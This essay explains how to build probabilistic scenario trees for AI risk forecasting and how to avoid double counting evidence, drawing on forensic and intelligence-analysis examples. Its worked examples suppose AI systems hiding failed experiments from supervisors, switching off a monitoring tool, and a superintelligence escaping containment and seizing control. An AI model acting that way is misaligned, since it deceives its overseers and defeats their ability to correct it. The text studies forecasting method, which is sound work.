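# Probabilistic scenario trees for AI development, and how to avoid counting evidence twice

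## What a scenario tree is and how its probabilities combine

A scenario tree is a branching diagram of possible developments in which each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it. Forecasters use these trees for questions about artificial intelligence that are too large to answer in one step, such as whether AI systems will come to do most scientific research or whether a powerful system will escape its developers' control. Unlike house fires or car accidents, these events have no statistical record, but a forecaster can split each one into smaller developments, estimate the probability of each development given those before it, and combine the estimates by the rules of probability. Combining the estimates is simple arithmetic, but making them is hard and invites double counting, which means giving evidence too much weight by crediting it again as if it were new.

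According to Shenoy's *A New Pruning Method for Solving Decision Trees and Game Trees* (1995), Raiffa and Schlaifer formulated the decision tree in 1961, building on the game trees that von Neumann and Morgenstern described in 1944. A decision tree includes choices as well as chance events, and it ends in payoffs. A forecaster who wants only probabilities can leave out the choices and payoffs.

### Stages, branches and paths

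A stage is an event or condition that may or may not occur. The tree starts from a single point, the root, and divides at every stage into branches, usually one for "yes" and one for "no". A path starts at the root, follows one branch at each stage, and ends at a point called a leaf. Each leaf represents one combination of outcomes across all the stages. The leaves exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to 1.

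The numbers on the branches are conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. With P(A,B) for the probability that both happen, the definition is P(B|A) = P(A,B) / P(A), and multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the chain rule:

P(A,B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

With a third stage, the rule becomes P(A,B,C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B). Each factor is conditional on everything earlier on the path, and their product is the probability of the path. The rule holds whether or not A causes B or comes first in time.

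In Shenoy's medical example, 10 per cent of patients have a certain disease, 80 per cent of those with the disease develop a pathological state, and 70 per cent of people in that state show a symptom. The probability that a patient has all three is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. Strictly, the last factor should be the probability of the symptom given both the state and the disease. Shenoy can drop the disease because he assumes that, once the pathological state is known, the disease doesn't change the probability of the symptom. A forecaster who drops a condition from a tree about AI needs the same justification.

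(Shenoy himself keeps the term "scenario tree" for a diagram with path probabilities at the leaves and no probabilities on the branches. Either version can be worked out from the other. The branch probabilities are the more useful ones here, because they are the numbers that people can estimate and argue about one at a time.)

### A worked example with two stages

Let A be "AI systems do most AI research by a given date" and B "such systems act against their developers' intentions at scale". Suppose that P(A) = 0.4, P(B|A) = 0.3 and P(B|not A) = 0.05. The figures are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. The tree has four leaves:

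| Path | Calculation | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| A, not B | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| not A, but B | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 |
| neither | 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.57 |

B occurs at two of these leaves, so P(B) = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 gives only 0.12, the probability that A and B both occur. P(B|A) also differs from P(A|B). In this tree P(B|A) is 0.3, while P(A|B) is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8, so if such misbehaviour occurs, it most likely occurs in a world where AI systems do most of the research.

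Some trees have only one path to the outcome, so its probability is a single product. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that calculates the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. The scenario requires all three steps, so there are no other branches to add. The product covers only that scenario and excludes harm that arises in other ways, such as an accident without misuse.

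In this example, an error of a given size affects P(B) most when it is in P(B|not A), which may seem the least important estimate. Raising P(A) by 0.1 raises P(B) by 0.025. Raising P(B|A) by the same amount adds 0.04, and raising P(B|not A) adds 0.06, because A is less likely than not.

### Changing the numbers when evidence arrives

Forecasters revise a tree with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of A are P(A) divided by P(not A), so a probability of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 2 to 3. For a piece of evidence E the rule is:

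odds of A after E = odds of A before E × P(E|A) / P(E|not A)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so even a spectacular demonstration should not change a forecaster's odds if the forecaster thought it equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false.

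Suppose a developer reports that its systems have finished a long research project without help, and a forecaster puts the probability of such a report at 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of A rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and P(A) rises from 0.4 to about 0.67.

If the report bears on B only through A, P(B|A) and P(B|not A) stay the same, and P(B) becomes 0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 0.22. Using the report to raise P(B|A) as well would count it twice. A forecaster can reach the same P(B) by updating B directly, but this requires a smaller likelihood ratio than the 3 used for A. When B is true, A is true 80 per cent of the time, so the probability of the report is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. When B is false, A is true only about 33 per cent of the time, so the probability of the report is about 0.33. The likelihood ratio for B is therefore about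 1.6.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have drawn related diagrams for decades, chiefly to study accidents. One of these, the event tree, is described by Touzet and colleagues as running forward from a starting event and branching on whether each safeguard works. In their AI example, a developer releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. A scenario tree also runs forward, but it doesn't have to begin with an accident or a release, and its stages can be research results or political decisions as well as safeguards.

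A fault tree works backward from a failure, called the "top event", to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Logic gates connect the layers. An AND gate requires every cause beneath it to be present, while an OR gate requires at least one. The analyst can then look for the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the failure. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence of an accident and a fault tree for the chance that a particular safeguard fails.

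An early fault tree for AI is ASI-PATH, which Barrett and Baum (2016) presented in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The top event is a catastrophe that such a system causes after seizing control from humanity. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold:

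- superintelligence through an AI's repeated improvement of itself is possible;
- people build a "seed AI" that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The probabilities of the six conditions can't be estimated separately and then multiplied, because more than one condition depends on when the seed AI is created. They note that an earlier seed AI might improve more slowly, which would help containment, but would leave less time to design safe goals. Each probability therefore has to be conditional on the other conditions.

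The choice of gates can affect a tree's result as much as the probabilities assigned to its events. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI (safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and a residual category). They mark the gate above them "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one measure would be enough or all four were necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure fails independently with probability 0.5. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, with a probability of about 0.06. If all four are necessary, the probability that safety fails is about 0.94, and a more precise estimate than 0.5 would not resolve a difference that large.

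A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a dependence. Each node has conditional probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Because one node can have arrows to several others, a network can show a common factor, an unknown feature of the world that makes several stages more or less likely together. For example, if alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) is harder than people think, a safety test may miss a flaw and a safeguard may also fail. A network shows both as effects of one cause. A scenario tree can represent the same dependence through its conditional probabilities, but the reader has to infer the reason from the numbers.

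Networks also need fewer probabilities than trees. A complete tree of yes/no stages needs one probability for every fork, which means 7 for three stages and 511 for nine. Shenoy's medical case has three variables but needs only five probabilities, because the symptom depends on the pathological state alone. However, Touzet and colleagues point out that the arrows are themselves a strong assumption that is difficult to validate in full.

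### Narrative scenarios

Much of the best-known writing about the future of AI tells a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the arrival of superhuman AI period by period. The team wrote each period to follow from the one before until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the "race" ending, they wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises, and they published both. The resulting scenario is a tree with a single fork. It leaves out the many other points at which events could have gone differently.

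The stated aim of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, but its form as a single story affects how one should read it. The year in the title was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* also puts the step from automating most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within 2027, and adds that this could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. A single story can show only one speed. Even if every step in it is the most likely one available, the whole story can be improbable. For example, ten steps with a conditional probability of 0.8 each give a path probability of about 0.11.

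Other narratives are further from being predictions. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, is explicitly a recommendation. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built the scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes/no parameters, including whether AI systems can greatly speed up AI research and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. The nine parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, some of which begin the same way and split at a distinctive event. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, to draw attention to each possible future and the decisions leading to it.

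CFG still made judgements of probability. It excluded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it considered that combination unrealistic. In a tree, the combination would have a conditional probability close to zero. CFG also excluded a future with powerful openly available models but no large-scale misuse, because it was less relevant to policy, not because it was unlikely. A reader who sees only the finished stories cannot tell which futures the team left out as improbable and which it found less useful.

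*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) develops a method for analysing international crises with scenario trees that do not require numerical probabilities. Analysts can use rankings and qualitative likelihoods where precise figures are unavailable. This is reasonable when the study is mainly about actors' aims, but without numbers analysts cannot multiply probabilities along a path or add them up across the leaves.

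### What a tree is for

The overall probability is the most visible output of a scenario tree, but often not the most useful one. Suppose two forecasters both put P(B) at 0.15. Forecaster X uses the numbers from the worked example. Forecaster Y thinks A is much more likely, at 0.8, but puts P(B|A) at only 0.175 and keeps P(B|not A) at 0.05. The totals are the same, 0.12 + 0.03 for X and 0.14 + 0.01 for Y. Yet X and Y disagree about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous that progress would be, and a survey of P(B) alone would not show this.

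The same two trees help in deciding what to watch. If A happens, X's probability of B rises from 0.15 to 0.30, while Y's rises only from 0.15 to 0.175. X therefore has good reason to follow every sign of automated research, while Y would learn more about B from tests of how such systems behave. Barrett and Baum intended ASI-PATH to help in this way even without numbers, by showing where the main uncertainties lie, which precursor events to monitor and where an intervention could reduce the risk. One key uncertainty they identified was which combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe, so they considered that a good subject for research.

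The total is still needed when a decision depends on it, such as when a regulator compares a risk with a preset limit. Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying risk for such purposes, and argue that a probability means little without a scenario behind it. They also warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. In the worked example, a forecaster who can say only that P(A) lies between 0.2 and 0.6 should report P(B) as between 0.10 and 0.20, and that range doesn't account for uncertainty about the two conditional probabilities.

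## When the same evidence is counted twice

News about AI often bears on more than one stage of a scenario tree. A report that AI systems have finished a long research project is relevant to a forecast of automated research, and may also be relevant to a forecast of how such systems will behave. The forecaster has to decide how much weight the report deserves at each stage. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026), which is about expert evidence in criminal trials, defines the double-counting fallacy as considering a piece of evidence more than once for or against a hypothesis. A scenario tree needs a narrower definition, because a forecaster can correctly consult one report at two stages. The forecaster double counts only by giving the report credit at one stage that it already received at another.

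### A test for double counting

Once the forecaster has evidence E, the chain rule for two stages becomes

P(A,B|E) = P(A|E) × P(B|A,E)

E appears in both factors, so a forecaster who considers it when judging both A and B is following the rule. The forecaster should check whether E still changes the probability of B after assuming A. If P(B|A,E) equals P(B|A), E gives no further information about B when A is true. If P(B|not A,E) also equals P(B|not A), then A screens off E from B, meaning that E doesn't change the probability of B for someone who knows whether A is true. Where E does make a difference, the forecaster should change P(B|A) only by the amount that E warrants given A, because any further change counts E twice.

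The worked example shows how large the error can be. In it, A stood for AI systems doing most AI research, B for such systems acting against their developers' intentions at scale, and E for the developer's report, which had a likelihood ratio of 3 for A. F is new evidence, an audit which finds that automated researchers have hidden failed experiments from their supervisors. Given A, F is twice as probable if B is true as if B is false.

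| What the forecaster does | Probability of A | Probability of B given A | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no evidence yet | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Credits E to A only | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credits E to A and the same 3 to B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Credits E to A and F to B | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

If A screens off the report from B, the correct path probability is 0.20. If the forecaster applies the ratio of 3 again, the odds of B given A rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 0.5625, and the path probability comes out almost twice as high as it should be. The audit also raises the odds of B given A, to 6:7, but that update is legitimate. If AI systems already did most AI research and everyone knew it, an old report that one developer's systems once finished a project would give no reason to expect worse behaviour from them, but the audit would still be informative.

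The last row of the table assumes that F does not change the probability of A. If the audit result is twice as probable with B as without it even when A is false, F is also weak evidence for A, because B is more common when A is true. The probability of A then rises to 0.71 and the path probability to 0.33. The calculation still uses F only once, and the rise in the probability of A follows from that single use.

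Forensic scientists face the same problem when a trace supports one hypothesis directly and a more important one indirectly. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) discusses a simplified version of a real rape case in which DNA on the alleged victim's clothing matched the suspect's. About 1 person in 100 would have matched, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 100 for the hypothesis that the DNA came from the suspect. Fenton and Neil calculate a ratio of only 4.8 for the hypothesis that he committed the offence. Nobody disputed that the two had been together, so his DNA could have reached her clothing in other ways. Using the ratio of 100 for the hypothesis of guilt would be the mistake in the third row of the table.

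### Evidence that bears on the later stage by two routes

This definition is hardest to apply when a report bears on B both through A and directly. Suppose the developer reports that the systems finished the project and that they switched off a monitoring tool while doing so. The forecaster can handle this by estimating the probability of the whole report in each kind of world, since assigning it to one stage would leave out its bearing on the other. Say the probability is 0.6 if A and B are both true, 0.3 if A is true and B is false, and 0.13 if A is false, whether or not B is true.

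Given A, the report's overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39, three times its probability without A (0.13), so the odds of A rise by a factor of 3. Among worlds with A, the report is twice as probable where B is true, so the odds of B given A rise by a factor of 2. The path probability is 0.67 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The report changes both stages without being counted twice, because the factor of 3 comes from comparing worlds with A to worlds without it, while the factor of 2 comes from comparing only worlds with A.

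A forecaster can still easily count the same evidence twice here by asking only how strongly the report supports B, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Part of that support comes from A being more common when B is true, and the forecaster already accounted for this when raising the probability of A. Using 2.7 instead of 2 at the second stage would give a path probability of 0.36. The definition still works in this hard case, but applying it requires a likelihood ratio for B that is conditional on A, and people don't naturally think of that number first.

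One finding can even support an early stage and count against a later one. The DNA trace in Fenton and Neil's case was so small that the laboratory could not tell what kind of tissue it came from. They assume that, if the DNA was the suspect's, the chance of finding only a tiny trace was 10 per cent if he had committed the offence and 80 per cent if he had not. When they add this to the match, the evidence still strongly supports the hypothesis that the DNA was his, but its likelihood ratio for the offence drops from 4.8 to 0.6, which slightly favours the defence. This result depends on the two percentages they assumed. Fenton and Neil say that the lawyers on both sides, the judge and the jury all took the match as strong support for the prosecution.

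The forecaster also has to apply the test with A assumed, since evidence that seems irrelevant to B can become relevant once A is assumed. Gebharter and Sikorski give the example of a suspect who visited the scene of a murder on another day, for unrelated reasons. By itself, the visit has no bearing on his guilt. But once an examiner concludes that the fingerprints at the scene are his, the visit makes them less incriminating, because he could have left them innocently that day.

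Something similar can happen in a tree about AI. Suppose that AI systems could take over most research (A) either because of a technical breakthrough or because developers stop checking their work, and that misbehaviour at scale (B) is more likely in the second case. News of a breakthrough raises P(A). It also lowers P(B|A), because if A happens, dropped checks are now less likely to be the cause. A forecaster who left P(B|A) unchanged for fear of double counting would set it too high.

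### Old arguments and overlapping evidence

Even without two stages, a forecaster can double count evidence about a single hypothesis by reusing an old argument as if it were new. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] One Argument Against An Army*, summarises a warning about this that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, published in August 2007. People tend to weigh each new counterargument by itself against everything they know in favour of their view. No single counterargument outweighs all of that, so they keep their view, and after rejecting several counterarguments this way they hold it more confidently than before.

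Suppose three independent arguments have each doubled the odds of a hypothesis, raising them from 1:1 to 8:1. Three counterarguments then arrive one at a time, also independent, and each should halve the odds, to 4:1, then 2:1, then 1:1. But a forecaster who weighs each new counterargument against all three supporting arguments will find each time that, together, they favor the hypothesis by 4 to 1. If she multiplies her odds by 4 each time, she ends at 512:1. If she stays at 8:1, she has still used the old arguments to cancel evidence that should have lowered her odds.

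Going back over old arguments is harmless when the forecaster returns to the original odds and works through the arguments on both sides. It may even be necessary, since people forget why they hold a view. The error is to start from odds that already include those arguments. Scenario writers can make the same error if they build a scenario from some data and then cite that data as confirmation.

It is harder to notice the problem when two pieces of evidence look different but overlap. Forecasters often multiply the likelihood ratios of separate items, and this is correct only if the items are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is given. For two items, the general rule is

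LR(E1,E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2|E1)

where the last factor is P(E2|E1,H) / P(E2|E1,not H) for a hypothesis H. Fenton and Neil illustrate this with a DNA match that has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness whose identification has a ratio of 5. If the witness knows nothing of the DNA result, the combined ratio is 500. If the witness has heard about the match before being asked, an identification becomes more likely whether or not the suspect is the right man. Fenton and Neil put its probability at 0.9 if he is and 0.3 if he isn't, so it adds a factor of only 3, and the combined ratio is 300.

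The same dependence makes a failure to identify the suspect stronger evidence in his favour. If the witness knows about the match and still doesn't recognise him, the combined ratio falls to about 14, compared with about 56 if the witness hadn't heard about it. Assuming independence therefore overstates the case against the suspect whether or not the witness identifies him.

Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, distinguish two ways testimony can be redundant. Two witnesses may report the same event, such as the defendant's presence at the scene. If the first witness is entirely credible, the second usually adds nothing, but if the first could not really have seen what happened, the second may be valuable. Or they may report different events, one of which makes the other very probable. Someone who believes the defendant was at the scene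 learns little more about his presence from a second witness who found his coat there.

Both kinds are common in news about AI. Two articles based on one press release report the same event. A developer's announcement of a more capable model and a customer's report that the model is doing better work describe different events, but anyone who believed the first would already expect the second. A forecaster should not treat the items in either pair as two independent signs of progress. Schum and Martin point out that an earlier item can instead make a later one more valuable than it would have been alone. Multiplying the separate ratios then gives the evidence too little weight.

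Wrongly assuming that items of evidence are independent can cause an error in the likelihood, which is the probability of all the evidence given a hypothesis. In *Evidence Evaluation*, Renooij proved that this error is at most 0.25 when exactly two items depend on each other. She then simulated ten kinds of network with two to four items of evidence, using 1,000 random probability distributions for each kind. The largest error was about 0.30, and the average for each kind was between roughly 0.02 and 0.06. She also showed that errors from different dependencies can cancel in the likelihood ratio.

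These limits apply to each likelihood, not to the ratio of two likelihoods, so they are less reassuring to a forecaster than they may seem. Suppose an item of evidence has a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and a second item is a copy of it. The correct combined ratio is 5, but multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.25 / 0.01, or 25. The errors in the two likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.09, both within Renooij's limit, yet the ratio is five times too high. Renooij notes that programs which sort cases into categories often perform well despite assuming independence. They can do so because they only need to rank the right category first, but a forecaster who multiplies probabilities along a path needs their actual values.

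### Reasoning through a stage that nobody has observed

A forecaster can also give evidence too much weight by treating a probable stage as an established one. After the developer's report, A has a probability of 0.67. It is tempting to reason that automated research is now likely, and that its probability of leading to misbehaviour is 0.3, so the probability of misbehaviour is 0.3. But A may still be false. If A screens off E from B, the correct formula is

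P(B|E) = P(B|A) × P(A|E) + P(B|not A) × P(not A|E)

which gives the earlier figure of about 0.22. The difference between 0.22 and 0.30 is credit for a development that hasn't occurred.

This formula also limits how much evidence about A can raise the probability of B. Even proof of A would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.30, which multiplies the odds of B by about 2.4. No report that bears on B only through A can justify a larger factor. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes the same effect in military intelligence. An analyst may infer an enemy's striking-force posture from observed activity, then a set of indications from the posture, and finally the likely course of action. Each uncertain link weakens the effect of the original observation on the conclusion. If an indicator has little connection with any course of action, near certainty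 about the indicator will hardly change the forecast.

An unobserved stage may also lie between an event and the report of it. Schum and Martin insist on distinguishing the event from the report, and argue that earlier studies of witnesses' credibility often confused them. The likelihood ratio of 3 for the developer's report illustrates the difference. Suppose the probability that AI systems really did finish a project without help is 0.7 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false, a ratio of 7. Suppose also that the developer would issue such a report 80 per cent of the time if the claim was true, and about 13 per cent of the time if it was false or exaggerated. The probability of the report is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.6, if A is true, and about 0.2 if A is false, which gives a ratio of 3. A forecaster who took the claim at face value would use 7 and put A at 0.82 instead of 0.67.

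Psychologists have found that people who are unsure which category something belongs to tend to consider only one category when they infer its other features, when they should weigh all the possibilities. Forecasters make the same error when they treat a probable stage as settled. Evidence on double counting comes from experiments in which Schum and Martin asked people to judge the same legal evidence in several equivalent ways. When participants had to combine a large body of evidence in their heads, they gave redundant testimony too much weight and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroborating. These inconsistencies disappeared when they assessed the logical details of the same evidence one at a time. This supports breaking a forecast into stages, though a court case with witnesses is far better defined than the future of AI.

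Johnson and Halpin tested a computer aid built on their model with more than 20 intelligence officers, including those in a pilot study. The officers read 50 messages about a military unit on manoeuvres near a border and estimated the probabilities that it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some judged each message against the enemy's posture and let the computer carry the result forward. Others judged it directly against the three courses of action. Officers who used the system tended to identify the enemy's actual choice earlier and give it a higher probability, and those with the multistage version did better than those with the single-stage version. Johnson and Halpin had supplied the probabilities linking the stages, so they called for further checks on whether this had biased the comparison. The study did not measure double counting. Most officers did not expect the system to make forecasts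 more accurate.

Their model does contain a useful bookkeeping rule. The analyst enters each message at the stage it relates to most directly, which may be posture, the intermediate indications or the course of action itself. The conditional probabilities between stages then determine how the message affects the conclusion. In the AI tree, the developer's report goes in at A and the audit at B. The rule assumes that each item bears on other stages only through the one where the analyst enters it. The rule therefore doesn't work for the report about the disabled monitoring tool, which needs a separate probability for each combination of A and B.

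People can also change their minds too little in response to evidence. Johnson and Halpin cite laboratory research in which this happened on simple, single-stage problems because people combined the evidence badly, even though they judged each item well. A forecaster who responds to warnings about double counting by discounting everything may make the same error.

### How a Bayesian network keeps evidence from returning

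In a longer chain of reasoning, a forecaster can apply the same evidence twice to the same stage. The forecaster might reason that the developer's report makes automated research more likely, that this makes misbehaviour at scale more likely, and that the higher risk of misbehaviour is further evidence that automated research is coming. In the last step, the forecaster counts the report a second time as evidence for automated research.

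Programs for Bayesian networks prevent double counting by restricting what neighbouring nodes pass to each other. Judea Pearl set out the method in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), which Fenton and Neil cite among the sources of the efficient algorithms in current software. Each node sends each neighbour a set of numbers, called a message, that summarises all the evidence the node has received except what came from that neighbour.

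The calculation for the two-stage tree goes as follows:

1. The message from E to A consists of the two likelihoods, 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false.
2. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of A and not A gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which form the message from A to B.
3. At B, the program calculates 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.078 for B and 0.282 for not B. Dividing 0.078 by the total of 0.36 gives the correct probability of B, about 0.22.
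4. The message from B back to A covers only evidence that arrived at B from other directions. There is none yet, so the message is 1 for A and 1 for not A, and the probability of A stays at 0.67.

If the audit F is now added at B, and its result has a probability of 0.6 if B is true and 0.3 if B is false, the message from B back to A changes to 0.39 for A and 0.315 for not A. This raises the probability of A to 0.71, the figure reached earlier. The message excludes the increase in B that came from the report, so only the audit has a new effect on A.

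The method is exact when there is only one route between any two nodes. If there are several, evidence can leave a node by one route, return by another and be counted again. A common factor that affects several stages can create such a loop. One remedy is to merge the nodes in the loop into a larger node so that only one route remains, but the merged node needs a probability for every combination of the original nodes' values. Fenton and Neil note that exact calculation is infeasible for networks in general, and that even their small legal examples are extremely laborious to calculate by hand.

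A simpler safeguard works for a tree with few leaves. The forecaster multiplies each leaf's probability by the probability of the evidence given that leaf, once, and then divides each result by the total of the results. In the worked example, updating on the report E changes the four leaf probabilities from 0.12, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.57 to 0.20, 0.47, 0.02 and 0.32. All the branch probabilities follow from these numbers, so the forecaster never has to apply the report again. The forecaster must still judge how probable the report is at each leaf, and must judge overlapping items of evidence together.

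### When one person's conclusion is another person's evidence

The calculations so far assume one person handles all the evidence. In larger projects, one analyst may estimate a stage and another may combine the estimates, and the second often can't tell what went into the first one's number. Courts divide the work similarly. An expert decides whether a fingerprint belongs to the suspect, and a judge or jury decides whether the suspect is guilty.

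Gebharter and Sikorski describe a fingerprint examiner who finds a match but is only just confident enough to report it. The examiner then hears that the DNA from the same weapon does not match. DNA analysis is more reliable, so the examiner becomes less confident and reports that the fingerprints don't match either. This may well make the examiner's own judgement more accurate. But the court receives what look like two independent results in the suspect's favour and acquits him, although in this story he is guilty. If the two results had conflicted, the court might have asked for more evidence.

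To prevent this, many forensic scientists follow a principle that the US National Commission on Forensic Science set out in 2016. An examiner may use additional information only if it changes how probable the traces are, assuming either that they came from the suspect or that they didn't. The DNA result fails this test because it has no effect on what the fingerprints look like once we know whose they are. Possible contamination of a DNA sample passes because it affects what the laboratory will find.

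Gebharter and Sikorski show that the principle doesn't always prevent double counting. They consider six ways the additional information could be causally related to the suspect's guilt, the source of the traces and the traces themselves. If the court treats the expert's conclusion and the additional information as independent, it counts twice any information that the expert also used, in all six cases. If the court reasons correctly about causes, it double counts only in some of them. It doesn't double count information about contamination, because contamination has no bearing on guilt once the court knows whose DNA it is. Nor does it double count a second examiner's opinion on the same fingerprints, which the principle would needlessly forbid. But a motive for the murder bears on guilt whoever left the fingerprints, so if the expert takes it into account, the court counts it twice.

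Another of their examples combines two routes, as the report about the disabled monitoring tool did. The expert has to decide from the suspect's belongings whether he was at the scene. The additional information is that someone else planted the belongings to frame him. This changes the probability of finding them, so the Commission's principle lets the expert use it. But it also bears directly on guilt, so the court will use it again.

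Gebharter and Sikorski therefore propose a different rule for courts that reason causally. The expert may use additional information if the answer to the expert's question screens that information off from guilt, or if the information screens the answer off from guilt. For other courts they propose a stricter rule, under which the expert uses only information that the court doesn't have. The stricter rule is safer but less accurate, since a DNA expert can judge the effects of contamination better than a jury can. They prefer the causal rule and think a short course would prepare judges and juries for it, but they don't report testing one.

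The causal rule also depends on treating the expert's conclusion as certain, which repeats the mistake of treating a probable stage as established. An examiner who reports a match may be only 80 per cent sure. If the court knew the true source of the fingerprints, a second examiner's opinion would add no evidence about guilt, but the court doesn't know that for certain. Even a court that reasons well could therefore find the second opinion informative, and it couldn't tell how much of that opinion was already in the report.

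Reporting likelihood ratios avoids part of this difficulty. Fenton and Neil note that professional guidelines recommend them for expert witnesses, because a ratio describes the strength of the evidence without including the expert's prior opinion of the hypothesis. The same practice would help people who build a tree together. If an analyst passes on only the updated probability of A, 0.67, a colleague who has also read the developer's report may apply the factor of 3 again and arrive at 0.86. The analyst can help prevent this by passing on the starting probability of 0.4, the factor of 3 and the name of the report, so the colleague can see that the report has already been counted.

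## Judging a later stage as if the earlier ones had happened

A forecaster who avoids counting evidence twice can still make the opposite error and update too little. If the earlier stages on a path are unlikely, people in a world where they had happened would have learned things about AI and its developers that nobody knows today. A forecaster who judges the later stages with today's beliefs ignores those lessons, so the later probabilities tend to come out too low, and multiplying them compounds the error.

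### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's name for reaching too low a probability by multiplying poorly judged stages is the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes his account of it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) and replies to it. Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

- People multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even people who know the rule update less when they imagine the earlier stages coming true than they would if they saw it happen.
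- People overlook alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could come about without it.
- People favour middling probabilities. Anyone who lists enough stages can therefore drive the product towards zero, and a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more.

His main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that in August 2015 Silver outlined "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Gizmodo reports that in a podcast that month he gave Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning. An even chance of surviving each of the six stages would give about 1.6 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

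Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the late stages using his initial view of Trump. But if Trump were still winning in March, that would have shown the initial view to be mistaken. As an illustration, suppose Silver had begun with 0.5 and then raised his estimate at each stage, to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The product would have been about 13 per cent. Trump would still have been an outsider, but about eight times as likely to win as he would be with six even chances.

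One nomination can't show that 2 per cent was a bad forecast, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Silver may also have been slow to learn from events he had seen. This would be a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky complains about, which involves events that a forecaster only imagines. About six months before Silver conceded that Trump would win, he still put the odds at "(considerably) less than 20 percent". According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, but FiveThirtyEight, Silver's website, had committed itself to the six stages.

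### How a common factor raises the later probabilities

A small example shows why the later probabilities should rise. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: developers fail to align a system, their tests miss the flaw, and their safeguards don't contain the system. All three depend on how hard alignment is, and it is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each failure has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy, and the failures are independent of one another at either level of difficulty.

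Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A forecaster who multiplies these figures gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The true joint probability is the average over the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.3645 + 0.0135 = 0.378

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates on each assumed stage. The first stage is three times as probable in a hard world as in an easy one, so the odds of a hard world rise from 1:1 to 3:1 when the forecaster assumes that stage, and to 9:1 when the forecaster also assumes the second.

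| Stage | Probability of a hard world, given the earlier stages | Probability of the stage, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Tests miss the flaw | 0.75 | 0.75 |
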